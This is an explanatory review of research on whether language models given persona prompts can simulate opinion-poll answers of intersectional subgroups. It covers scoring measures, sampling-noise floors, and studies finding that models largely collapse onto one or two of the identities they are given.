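# Do richer persona descriptions improve language-model simulation of intersectional subgroups?

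## What are intersectional subgroups and richer personas, and how is a simulation scored?

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model whom to answer as. A researcher might write "You are a 70-year-old Hispanic woman", add a question from an opinion poll, and record the option the model picks. Repeating this with many personas and questions gives an estimate of how a group of people would answer, without interviewing them. Political scientists and market researchers are interested in this method because interviews are slow and expensive.

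Each stated fact about the persona, such as age, party or religion, is an attribute. People who share two or more stated attributes form an intersectional subgroup, such as Black Republicans or Hispanic women over 65. Simulation would be most useful for these groups because polls reach so few of their members. Intuitively, a longer description should help, since "Republican" alone leaves out most of what there is to know about a Black Republican. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as a good simulation, and researchers have used several measures that may give different results.

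### Silicon sampling and its single-trait scores

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each person's survey record into a short first-person text. For the 2012 and 2016 elections, the text covered ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and state of residence. They gave the text to GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, and recorded the probability that the sentence "In 2016, I voted for..." would continue with the Republican or the Democrat.

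The reasoning behind this is easiest to see in symbols. Write V for the vote and B for a person's background. A language model holds some joint distribution over the two, which splits into

$$P(V,B)=P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model's own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), reflects the people who wrote its training text, and they do not resemble the electorate. So Argyle and colleagues drew backgrounds from a representative survey instead. The simulation's accuracy then depends on P(V | B), the model's estimate of how people with a given background vote. The researchers called the quality of that estimate "algorithmic fidelity", meaning how closely the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social context in a model match those in human subpopulations.

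GPT-3's overall vote shares matched the respondents' well. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among respondents, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%. In 2020 it overestimated Trump's share, at 47.2% compared with 41.2%.

Argyle and colleagues hoped that the method would extend to combinations of groups, and their introduction mentions female Republicans and Black immigrants. Their personas carried up to ten attributes, but their table reports results for groups defined by only one, such as men, women, Black respondents, Hispanic respondents, churchgoers and independents. Scoring this way can hide errors within a group. Among Black respondents in 2012, GPT-3's vote matched the real person's vote 97% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31. Nearly all of these respondents had voted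 for Barack Obama, so a model that returned a Democratic vote for every Black persona would have matched about as often while getting every Black Romney voter wrong.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, studied opinions in general rather than votes. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. For every question they computed the real answers of 60 demographic groups, each again defined by one trait, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. On 500 contentious questions they tried to steer nine models towards 22 of these groups. The prompts gave only the group label, with no details about any particular person. They presented it as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a free-text reply to a biographical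 question, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question the researchers kept the wording that worked best, which favours the models, and still found only modest gains. Groups that a model had matched poorly at the start remained behind the others.

A simulation's overall match can reveal little about how well it captures intersections. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) built personas without individual records, drawing race, gender, age, party and four other attributes separately from the survey's overall distribution of each. These personas have the right shares of Black people and of Republicans, but the method doesn't keep Black Republicans as rare as they are in reality. In ten repeated runs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the 2020 vote, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents and 55.6% with personas copied from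 real records. Scrambling the combinations of traits did no visible harm to the overall match and, if anything, improved it. Sun and colleagues also scored 23 subgroups, each defined by a single trait.

Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a paper on how the aggregate fidelity of synthetic respondents varies from item to item, cites a review of 25 studies in which some outcomes match well but other studies report distorted groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of drawing samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and finds that both diverge meaningfully from the human reference samples.

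### What "intersectional" means

The term "intersectional" comes from legal scholarship. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised US antidiscrimination law, feminist theory and antiracist politics for treating race and gender as mutually exclusive categories of experience, which she called a single-axis framework. In 1976, for example, a federal court held that Black women could not sue General Motors for discrimination as a group of their own. They would have had to show discrimination against Black people generally or women generally, but the company employed both Black men and white women. On Crenshaw's account, what Black women face is more than racism and sexism added together, so studying each in isolation will miss it.

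Survey researchers mean something much narrower. They take all respondents who share a given combination of attributes, called a cell, and measure how their answers are distributed over a fixed list of options. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), a study of Pew data that supplies most of the noise figures below, states explicitly that such a test neither captures nor contradicts Crenshaw's account. This seems right. Even if Black women's poll answers could be explained by adding a race difference and a gender difference, her argument about how courts and employers treat Black women would be unaffected.

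### Four ways to say more about a persona

A researcher can enrich the prompt "You are a Black Republican" by adding attributes, such as being a 58-year-old woman who has a college degree, attends church weekly and lives in Georgia. The values may come from one respondent's record, as in Argyle and colleagues, or from population statistics, as in Sun and colleagues.

The researcher can instead write a backstory, a life narrative in the first person that comes before the question. The persona might tell where she grew up and why she left the party that her parents voted for. (Argyle and colleagues use the word "backstory" for their own prompts, but those are lists of attributes put into sentences.)

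A language model can also invent an occupation, a family, hobbies and opinions to go with the label. This takes little effort and can produce any amount of text, but the added facts then come from the same sort of system whose knowledge of the group is in doubt.

Finally, the detail can come from a real person, for example from an interview transcript or from a Black Republican respondent's answers to other questions in the same survey.

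These options overlap because attributes and narratives are kinds of text, while models and real people are sources of it. A life story, for example, can come from either a model or a real person. So when a long persona does better than a short one, it matters where the facts came from as well as how many there were. Researchers are also free to choose how much demographic information to include. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats this as one of four decisions that could change how well a silicon sample agrees with human data, along with the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, and how the survey scales are sampled.

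There is a complication that applies to all four. Every added fact shrinks the group that the persona describes. A 58-year-old churchgoer from Georgia is one kind of Black Republican, and her answers are not an estimate for all of them. To get back to the subgroup a researcher has to average over many detailed personas:

$$P(V\mid A,B)=\sum_{c}P(V\mid A,B,c)\;P(c\mid A,B).$$

Here A and B are the two attributes of interest, and c ranges over the possible extra details. Both factors have to be right. If a model gives nearly every Black Republican persona a small business and a history of army service, the average will be wrong even if each persona answers as such a person would. A survey record supplies realistic values of c for the facts it contains, within the limits of its sample, but invented details are not guaranteed to be realistic.

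### Why real data run thin

Checking a simulated subgroup requires comparing it with real members of that subgroup, and there are seldom enough of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used seven traits from 15 waves of the Pew panel, fielded from 2017 to 2021: age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). These give 21,600 possible combinations, but the waves had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each. Even in the largest wave, more than half of the combinations must be empty, and in practice far more are, because many respondents share the common combinations.

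Two or three traits at a time are more manageable, but not by as much as one would like. A single wave contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. If half of the thirty give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.18,$$

or 18 percentage points either way. The true share could be anything from about a third to about two thirds. Survey weights, which correct for some kinds of people being easier to recruit than others, make it worse. In these data weighting costs a little under half of the effective sample on average, which would push the margin to about 25 points. Getting it down to 5 points would take nearly 400 Black Republicans even without weights. Pooling waves doesn't help either, since each wave asked different questions.

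So the shortage that makes simulation attractive also makes it hard to tell whether a simulation is any good.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The most common yardstick in this literature is easy to compute. Total variation distance (TV) is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for one distribution to match another. For two distributions p and q over the same options,

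$$TV(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

The half is there because each person who switches counts twice in the sum, once at the option they leave and once at the option they join. Rennard and Xypolopoulos illustrate it with a question about worrying over paying bills:

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
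| Difference | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.19 |

Ignoring their signs, the differences add up to 0.44, and half of that is the TV, 0.22. This means 22% of high earners would have to start worrying "a lot" for the group to match the public. (Rennard and Xypolopoulos print the last two differences as +0.02 and +0.20, presumably from unrounded shares, which gives the same TV.) The same calculation scores a simulation, with the model's answers in one row and the real cell's in the other.

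TV ignores the order of the options. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", TV gives the same error for a model that puts all its weight on "a fair amount" as for one that puts it all on "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues rejected TV for that reason and used the Wasserstein distance, which increases the further answers have to move along the scale. They rescaled it so that 1 is a perfect match. On the bills question, the public and the high earners would score about 0.80. Both measures are reasonable, and studies of richer personas use both, but a result in one can't be converted into the other.

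### The sampling-noise floor

Imagine a simulator that knows the exact distribution of opinion among all Black Republicans in the country. Scored against the thirty in a Pew wave it would still miss, because those thirty are a chancy sample of the rest. For a cell of n people the expected miss is approximately

$$E[TV]\approx\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

On a four-option question with evenly split answers, this is about 0.15 for twenty respondents and 0.07 for a hundred. If only thirty high earners had answered the bills question, a perfect simulator's expected score would be about 0.10, which is more than two fifths of the real distance between high earners and the public.

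Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured the noise directly. They randomly split every cell with at least forty respondents into two halves and computed the TV between them. Both halves come from the same group, so any distance between them is due to chance. The distance averaged 0.079 for groups with one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. This split-half distance is the sampling-noise floor, and a model's error means little until it is compared with the floor for cells with the same number of traits.

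The split-half figure is about twice what a perfect simulator would score against the whole cell, because each half has only half the people and the comparison involves two noisy estimates instead of one. A model that scored 0.120 on two-trait groups would be doing well but could still improve. The figures also exclude cells of fewer than forty people, where the noise is larger.

The noise floor rises with every trait added to a persona because the combinations have fewer members. A simulator of constant quality will therefore appear to get worse as researchers test it on finer groups. If a study reports only raw error, its results for rare combinations partly reflect how rare they are. In the Pew study, Republican atheists, a rare group, had a raw error of 0.277, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of it to noise in the real cell.

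*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark in the field, leaves out intersections because of this problem. It combines 20 datasets to test 45 models on simulating groups of people. The demographic part has 6,343 test cases from five large surveys, and each case specifies one attribute, such as an age of 30 to 49. Hu and colleagues write in a footnote that they would ideally have tested combinations too, such as women aged 30 to 49. But selecting on several characteristics shrinks the group and adds noise, and a reliable test would need more participants than they had.

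Given how they keep score, the decision was reasonable. A model gets 100 for a perfect match with the human distribution and 0 for doing no better than an even spread over the options:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(\text{human},\text{model})}{TV(\text{human},\text{even spread})}\right).$$

The formula has no term for sampling noise, so with thirty high earners answering the bills question, even a perfect simulator would be expected to score only about 55. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Hu and colleagues tested, averaged 40.8 on the benchmark, which has much larger groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead kept every cell with at least twenty respondents and estimated the noise. This approach gives little information about any single small cell, but an average over thousands of cells can still be informative.

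### Four things a simulation can get right

A low TV means the simulated distribution of answers is close to the group's actual one. This is one of four targets, and a simulation can meet one while missing another.

Individual accuracy measures how often a persona gives the same answer as the person it was built from. Take a group in which 70% say yes. A model that says yes for every member is right about 70% of individuals, but its distribution is off by a TV of 0.30. A model that says yes for a random 70% of them matches the group's distribution exactly but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So a change to the prompt could improve one score while worsening the other. In their third study, Argyle and colleagues wrote that they did not expect silicon subjects to match their human counterparts one by one, and they did not score individual matches. However, the agreement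 figures in their voting study do compare each simulated vote with the vote of the person behind the record.

Another measure is subgroup contrast, the difference between two groups' answers. If 60% of one group and 50% of another support a policy, a model that returns 55% for both is within 5 points each time but misses the difference that the researcher probably wanted to study. In the Pew data, the TV between Hispanic respondents and the public was 0.23 on a question about job worries, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the same distribution for Hispanic people as for the average American. On the bills question, it moved high earners in the right direction but two and a half times too far, to a TV of 0.55 from its own average American. This kind of exaggeration is called caricature. A model can also get the contrast right and the levels wrong. *Answering the persona,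 not the person* cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The higher correlation means the countries were in a better order, but it doesn't show whether any one country's average was correct.

The remaining target is spread, the variety of views within the group. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, for example on approval of Joe Biden. Real Democrats are less unanimous. Losing this variety is called flattening. Flattening increases TV, but so does the opposite error, and TV doesn't distinguish between them. If the real answers are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), a simulation of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) makes the group too uniform and one of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) makes it too divided, but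 both have a TV of 0.20.

Spread also depends on how the researcher gets a distribution out of the model. Some researchers read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters. Others run one persona per call and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked for one outcome at a time, but gave the correct 70 to 30 split when asked once to describe the distribution. A study that counts answers call by call could therefore report no disagreement within a subgroup, even though the same model would have described that disagreement if asked for the distribution.

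## Does a model given several identities use all of them?

A model told "You are a Black Republican" may not use both facts. It might answer much as it would for any Republican, with the word "Black" making no difference, and adding further attributes might not change the answer either. In August 2026 Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on the Pew data described above. As far as they know, they were the first to do so against the answers of real intersectional subgroups.

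Their cells of at least 20 respondents covered 31 groups with one attribute, 405 with two and 1,355 with three. Eight models simulated these groups' answers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and three small models with public weights (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each prompt listed the group's attributes and asked the model to spread 1,000 hypothetical members over the answer options. The attributes were the survey's own category labels, with no life story or other detail about any particular person. The models produced about 21 million simulated distributions, including repeat runs and side experiments. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent of the eight, were run on only two of the 15 waves.

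### What combining two identities looks like

As an invented example, suppose a question has three options and the whole population splits (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), while group A splits (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and group B splits (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). Group A differs from the population by (+0.10, 0, −0.10) and group B by (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05).

Under additive composition, people who belong to both groups depart from the population by the sum of the two:

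$$p_{AB}=p_{pop}+(p_A-p_{pop})+(p_B-p_{pop}).$$

The departures add up to (+0.05, +0.10, −0.15), so the combined group should split (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). A model that collapses onto A and ignores B would instead return A's answers, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The TV between these two predictions is 0.10.

### Real groups nearly add up

Addition is only a fair standard if real people's answers follow it. To check, Rennard and Xypolopoulos took every two-trait cell with at least 100 respondents and looked for the weights α and β that best fit

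$$p_{AB}-p_{pop}\approx\alpha\,(p_A-p_{pop})+\beta\,(p_B-p_{pop}).$$

Under additive composition both weights are 1, while under collapse one is 1 and the other is 0. Among real respondents, both median weights were 0.95. Combined groups also differed from the population by about as much as the sum predicts, so on average combining two identities had no extra effect. Particular combinations could still depart from this average, which covers a great many cells and questions. The result agrees with epidemiological work that the two researchers cite, in which adding up separate effects explains most of the health differences between combined groups.

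Intersectional subgroups can still be distinctive when the effects of traits are nearly additive, because adding two departures that point in different directions takes a group further from the population. In the invented example, the squared distance from the population is 0.020 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.035 for people in both. In the Pew data, after a correction for sampling noise, the average squared distance rose from 0.0082 for groups with one trait to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold increase overall (about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance). A simulation that uses all the attributes in its prompts should show a similar increase.

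### The contest between one identity and two

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the models' errors to find out which attributes influenced an answer. Each attribute tends to distort a model's answers in its own way, for example by putting too many people on one option. If both attributes of a combined group influence the answer, it should show both distortions. If only one does, the error should look like the error for that attribute alone.

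The invented example can show this with some equally invented model answers. Assume that the model gets the whole population right but makes a mistake about each group:

| | Real answers | Model's answers | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (+0.10, −0.10, 0) |
| Group B | (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) | (0.35, 0.50, 0.15) | (0, +0.10, −0.10) |
| Both, if the model combines A and B | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | (+0.10, 0, −0.10) |
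| Both, if the model uses only A | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (+0.15, −0.20, +0.05) |

If the model combines the identities, its error for the combined group equals the sum of its errors for A and B. If it uses only A, the error is much more like A's. The researchers compared errors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of differences point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the last row of the table, the error has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with A's error and only 0.28 with the sum, so the single identity would count as the better match.

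They ran this contest for every two-trait cell on every question. For GPT-4o-mini, their reference model, the better of the two single identities won 78.4% of the time. For the other seven models, the rate ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%, with GPT-5.5 at 79.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 77.8%.

A chance level of 50% is the wrong baseline for the 78.4%, because the comparison uses the better of two single identities, which favors the single-identity side when the results are noisy. The margins are also small, because a model's errors for different groups are similar. Even the error for a random unrelated attribute has a median cosine of 0.84 with the error for the combined group, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single identity.

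So the researchers measured what the contest would report if they knew the truth. They took GPT-4o-mini's actual errors for single attributes and added them in pairs, which imitates a model that combines identities perfectly. Then they added random variation copied from the differences between repeated runs of the same prompts. The single identity still won 40.3% of these contests. They also built cases from one attribute's error plus the same kind of variation, which imitates complete collapse. Here the single identity won 84.3%, since noise sometimes tips a case the other way. The real figure has to be placed between these two:

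$$\frac{78.4-40.3}{84.3-40.3}\approx0.87.$$

On this index, 0 means perfect addition and 1 means complete collapse. A score of 0.87 corresponds to the win rate that would result if 87% of cases collapsed completely and the rest combined perfectly. When the researchers recalculated the two endpoints from each model's own run-to-run variation, all eight models fell between 0.83 and 0.95.

The invented example leaves out that real models are also wrong about the population as a whole, by nearly as much as they are about the combined groups. The errors for A and B both include this shared error, so adding them counts it twice. Subtracting it once changes the range of the index only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.95.

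"Collapse" can mean that a model ignores B or gives it a very small weight, because the contest can't distinguish between the two. When the researchers fitted weights to the errors of seven models, the two weights added up to about 1, and the larger one was typically 88% of the total. I would rely little on the sum, because the shared population error pushes it towards 1 even for a model that combines identities well. The uneven split is better evidence. For GPT-4o-mini, the larger weight was still 82% of the total in the cases where the errors for the two attributes were least alike.

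Comparing the model with people avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers scored real respondents and GPT-4o-mini on the same cells, using departures from the population instead of errors. Among real respondents, the sum beat the better single identity in 44.4% of comparisons; noise would have limited even a perfectly additive population to 49.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum did so in 9.3% of comparisons, and the maximum possible given that model's noise was 29.7%.

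### A third attribute adds almost nothing

For three attributes, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the full sum with each single attribute and each pair on seven models, leaving out GPT-4o. The full sum did best in 7.8% to 10.0% of cases, a pair in 52% to 66%, and a single attribute in roughly a third.

The artificial cases matter even more here, because the sum of three noisy errors is compared with six alternatives. The full sum would fit best in only 67.2% of cases if a model combined all three identities perfectly, and still in 6.6% if it collapsed completely. The observed shares are close to the bottom of that range, at 0.92 to 0.98 on the index. A model given the persona of a young Hispanic Protestant therefore tends to produce answers that one or two of those identities would explain about as well. The researchers call this an identity budget of one to two dimensions.

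The single identity won between 75.3% and 83.4% of two-trait comparisons whether the researchers asked for the whole distribution, ran one persona per call or read the probabilities of the answer letters. The result also largely held when they changed the task framing or the order of the attributes.

They also tried the obvious remedy of telling the model to take both identities into account. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 79.4% without the instruction, 79.5% with it, and 79.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with both changes, its rate rising from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and to 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

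### Race and religion drop out most

A model that ignores one of two attributes would do the least damage by ignoring the one that matters less to people's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether models do this by finding, for each question, which of the two single-trait groups' real answers differed more from the population's. The models kept that group's attribute 53.3% to 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.4% to 52.2% expected by chance, so an attribute's effect on real answers had only a small influence on whether the models kept it.

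In pooled results from the five models with full coverage, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than it should have and religion 5 points less often, while gender survived 12.5 points too often. Yet religion and race had the strongest overall effects on answers in the survey itself. Race survived too rarely on all 15 topics, including the wave about racial issues. Within race and religion, the under-used labels were those of minorities. GPT-4o-mini under-used the labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish by 19 to 23 points, and over-used White by 16.

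Party doesn't dominate every other attribute in GPT-4o-mini's answers. It usually beats race and religion, in 73% and 72% of contests, but loses to age, education and income. The way the model handles single attributes may be a better explanation than party dominance. Real groups defined by religion differ from the population by an average total variation distance of 0.088, compared with 0.039 for gender. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 0.093 and 0.074. The model makes gender nearly as distinctive as religion, so when a prompt includes both, religion has less of an advantage than it has among real people.

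Training a language model to be an assistant could also make it under-use race, since companies may teach their models to be careful about the subject. To test this, the researchers compared the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. The base model already under-used race by 10.8 points. Assistant training changed this by 0.6 points, well below the change of about 6 points that the experiment could have detected. Mistral-7B gave similar results on a smaller set of questions. For these two models, most of the problem comes from the original training text or from how the model learns from it. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on GPT-5.5 or Claude, because their base models aren't public. GPT-5.5 under-used race a little less than the older models, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not.

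### Collapse and inaccuracy are separate defects

GPT-4o-mini was almost as inaccurate for groups with one attribute, where there is nothing to combine, as for groups with two. Its average total variation distance (TV) from the real answers was 0.212 with one attribute and 0.238 with two, and some of that increase comes from the higher noise floor in smaller cells. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that simulated Black Republicans are inaccurate because the model fails to use half of the description.

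An error of 0.212 is large for this survey. Groups defined by one trait differ from the population by an average TV of only about 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the trait. Using the survey's overall result for every such group would have produced less than half the model's error.

To separate the two defects, Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the additive formula to combine the model's own answers for each single identity. The error was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 from asking the model about the combined group. When they applied the formula to real answers from the single-identity groups instead, the error fell to 0.062. So nearly all of the inaccuracy comes from the model's wrong answers about single identities, and collapse currently adds almost none.

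The figure of 0.062 is somewhat too low, because Black Republicans are among the Black respondents and the Republicans whose answers go into the formula. When the researchers made the prediction from one random half of the sample and tested it on the other half, the TV was 0.106. Two halves of the same cell differed by 0.134, so the prediction is still about as accurate as the data could show.

Collapse should matter more as the single-identity errors shrink. In the invented example, a model with perfect answers for A and B that collapsed onto A would still miss the combined group by 0.10. GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but the two models collapsed at about the same rate. Collapse can also distort differences between subgroups without showing up in average accuracy. If "Black" has no influence next to "Republican", a simulation will find no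 difference between Black and white Republicans.

The success of plain addition also creates a problem for silicon sampling, because statisticians already have a method that relies on something similar. Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates an effect for each attribute from the whole sample, so the estimate for thirty Black Republicans also draws on the answers of all the other Black respondents and all the other Republicans. It then weights the predictions for each kind of person by how common that kind is in the population. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe it as the standard method for small cells and argue that simulations should be compared against it. They didn't make that comparison, but their simple formula had about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's error using the same survey. Both statistical methods, however, need a survey that asked the question, because otherwise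 there are no real single-trait answers to add up.

### Are unusual combinations harder to simulate?

Black Republicans and Republican atheists are much rarer than one would expect from the numbers of Black people, atheists and Republicans. Researchers call such combinations incongruous personas. According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) gave reason to expect that these personas would be the hardest to simulate. Liu and colleagues studied open-ended text, not the distribution of survey answers.

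In the raw Pew results, the rarest combinations also had the largest errors, but those cells are the noisiest. Subtracting the expected noise leaves an error of 0.178 for Republican atheists, which is below the average for typical combinations. After this correction, typical combinations had slightly larger errors across all profiles (a rank correlation of 0.13). Among cells with at least 100 respondents, where noise is small enough not to need correcting, error was not significantly related to how typical the combination was.

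I think this is good evidence against a large penalty for unusual combinations, but it doesn't settle the question for the rarest ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that when a model's own error is large, sampling noise adds less than its full expected amount to the measured distance. Subtracting the full amount therefore understates the model's error, especially in small cells. Looking only at large cells avoids this problem, but it leaves out groups such as the thirty Black Republicans in a single wave. The earlier claim could also be true for open-ended text, since a model may write an unconvincing essay as a Republican atheist and still answer poll questions about as accurately as it does for other groups.

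### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint, and its authors didn't register their analyses in advance. All the questions were multiple-choice and in English, and they came from one US panel between 2017 and 2021. The prompts didn't mention those years, so some of the error could reflect real changes in opinion since then. That affects the accuracy figures more than the collapse figures, which depend mainly on how a model's errors for different groups relate to each other.

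Collapse could also result from memorised survey data rather than from how models process identities. The answers of single-trait groups in these surveys are public, as part of OpinionQA, but no similar tables exist for combinations. A model that had memorised the single-trait answers and repeated the closest match would therefore appear to collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos reasoned that collapse should then be most common where the model's single-trait answers were most accurate. When they divided GPT-4o-mini's cases into thirds by that accuracy, the model collapsed to a single identity 78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7% of the time, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain the collapse.

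The most important limit here is that the personas were bare lists of at most three attributes. The researchers acknowledge that a model might combine identities differently if given life stories or interviews. Three later papers bear on whether the finding extends beyond short lists and beyond the model's answers.

#### Editing one fact in a long persona

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single trait affects a model's answers when it is part of a rich description. They took long synthetic profiles from DeepPersona, a persona generator, and either added one trait statement or replaced one field. They then measured how far the edit shifted the model's preference between two answers, in log odds, and compared this with the effect of the same trait in a short prompt. In base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,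 the trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had in the short prompt.

This looks like a severe version of collapse, in which almost any one fact disappears among the others, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the model's arithmetic. When the researchers reran one model, Qwen2.5, at higher precision, some of its results changed, although the retained effect was still only 3%. They also couldn't tell whether the trait mattered less because of what the other facts said, because the prompt was longer, or because of where the trait was stated. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) partly addresses the question of length. It describes a similar collapse in predicting engagement with tweets, and reports an experiment that varied the length of a persona while keeping its attributes fixed. The results suggested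 that the attributes interfere with one another, and that the load on the model's attention doesn't explain the collapse by itself.

The larger gap is that no human answers exist for the edited profiles, so nobody knows how much of the effect should have remained. Some shrinkage would be right, because the word "retired" by itself suggests that someone is old, probably has grown children and may own a home. Adding it to a profile that already states all of this should change the prediction less. Reducing the effect to a few percent seems too much, but Zhou and colleagues can't show that it is.

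A separate comparison with US survey data scored groups on four dimensions, one at a time. The models got the direction of a difference between two groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed 95% of the time. This fits the finding that much of the problem already appears with single identities.

They also paired a country (the United States or India) with a personal preference, such as willingness to take risks. Training after the base stage reduced the country's relative influence in three models when the preference was relevant to the question, and increased it in another. Training may therefore affect which identity has the most influence, even though it hardly changed the under-use of race in Llama and Mistral.

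#### An audit that finds mostly addition

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea of a general collapse. The researchers generated 10,000 synthetic Indian personas from templates, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, caste and religion. Thirteen open models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. The researchers then fitted a regression in which each attribute had a separate effect, and tested whether the combined effects of 738 pairs of attributes differed from the sum of their separate effects.

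The additive test corrects a common mistake in audits of bias. Suppose a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than the Hindu man. A Muslim woman who gets both increases is 5 points from the Hindu man (√(3² + 4²)), further than either of the others. Many audits would report that greater distance as an intersectional effect, although it comes only from adding the two increases. On artificial data with no interactions, a standard version of this rule flagged an average of 66 pairs, compared with 0.09 for the additive test.

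The additive test flagged only 3.0% of pairs in the models' real ratings on the nine trait scores, and 7.5% on the separate items. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in every model. If models used only one identity at a time, we might expect nearly all pairs to depart from addition.

Part of the conflict comes from different baselines. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared an attribute's effect in a pair with its effect alone. In the Indian study, every persona had all six attributes, so the regression measured each attribute's effect only with the other five present. Effects that shrink when other attributes are present can still be additive. A model that always ignored caste would also pass a test of additivity, with an effect of zero for caste.

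That doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because in the Pew study the surviving attribute changed from case to case, which should produce interactions. The test may have missed some that were too small to detect. In the main audit, no caste pair showed an interaction in more than four of the thirteen models, but when Rahul and colleagues changed only caste and class within otherwise identical personas, they found an interaction in twelve. The test also raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets when they rounded artificial answers to a questionnaire scale. The tasks differ as well, since judging a described person's personality may not work like answering a poll as a member of a group.

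I consider collapse well supported for opinion polls with short prompts, but an open question elsewhere. We can't tell from the Indian study whether additive ratings are accurate, because Rahul and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with.

#### Is the missing identity still inside the model?

When an attribute has no visible influence, the model may not have encoded it, or may have encoded it without using it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not determine which. To find out, Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined Mistral-7B's internal representations using 169 real two-trait subgroups from the Pew data, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats under 30.

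The method compares how far apart real groups are in their survey answers with how far apart the same groups are in the model's internal activity, at each of about a thousand places in the network. If Asian Hindus and Black Protestants answer differently, a faithful internal representation should also place them far apart. After a correction for searching so many places, the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63. Agreement was good for combinations of age and party or of education and income, but poor for race and religion, at 0.21 to 0.32.

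So the model contains a good deal of information about how combined groups differ, but very little of it affects its answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt reduced the error in predicting the new group's real answers by only about 0.004 from a total of about 0.37, or less than 2% (measured by Wasserstein distance, not TV). For an instruction-tuned version of the model, the reduction was 3.9%.

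Robbani concludes from this that the answers barely change, but the formula measures only how much closer they get to the right group's answers. A large change that brought them no closer would also score near zero. This may explain an apparent disagreement with the Pew study above, in which base models varied their answers between single-trait groups more than real people do. In both studies, the answers don't change in the right way.

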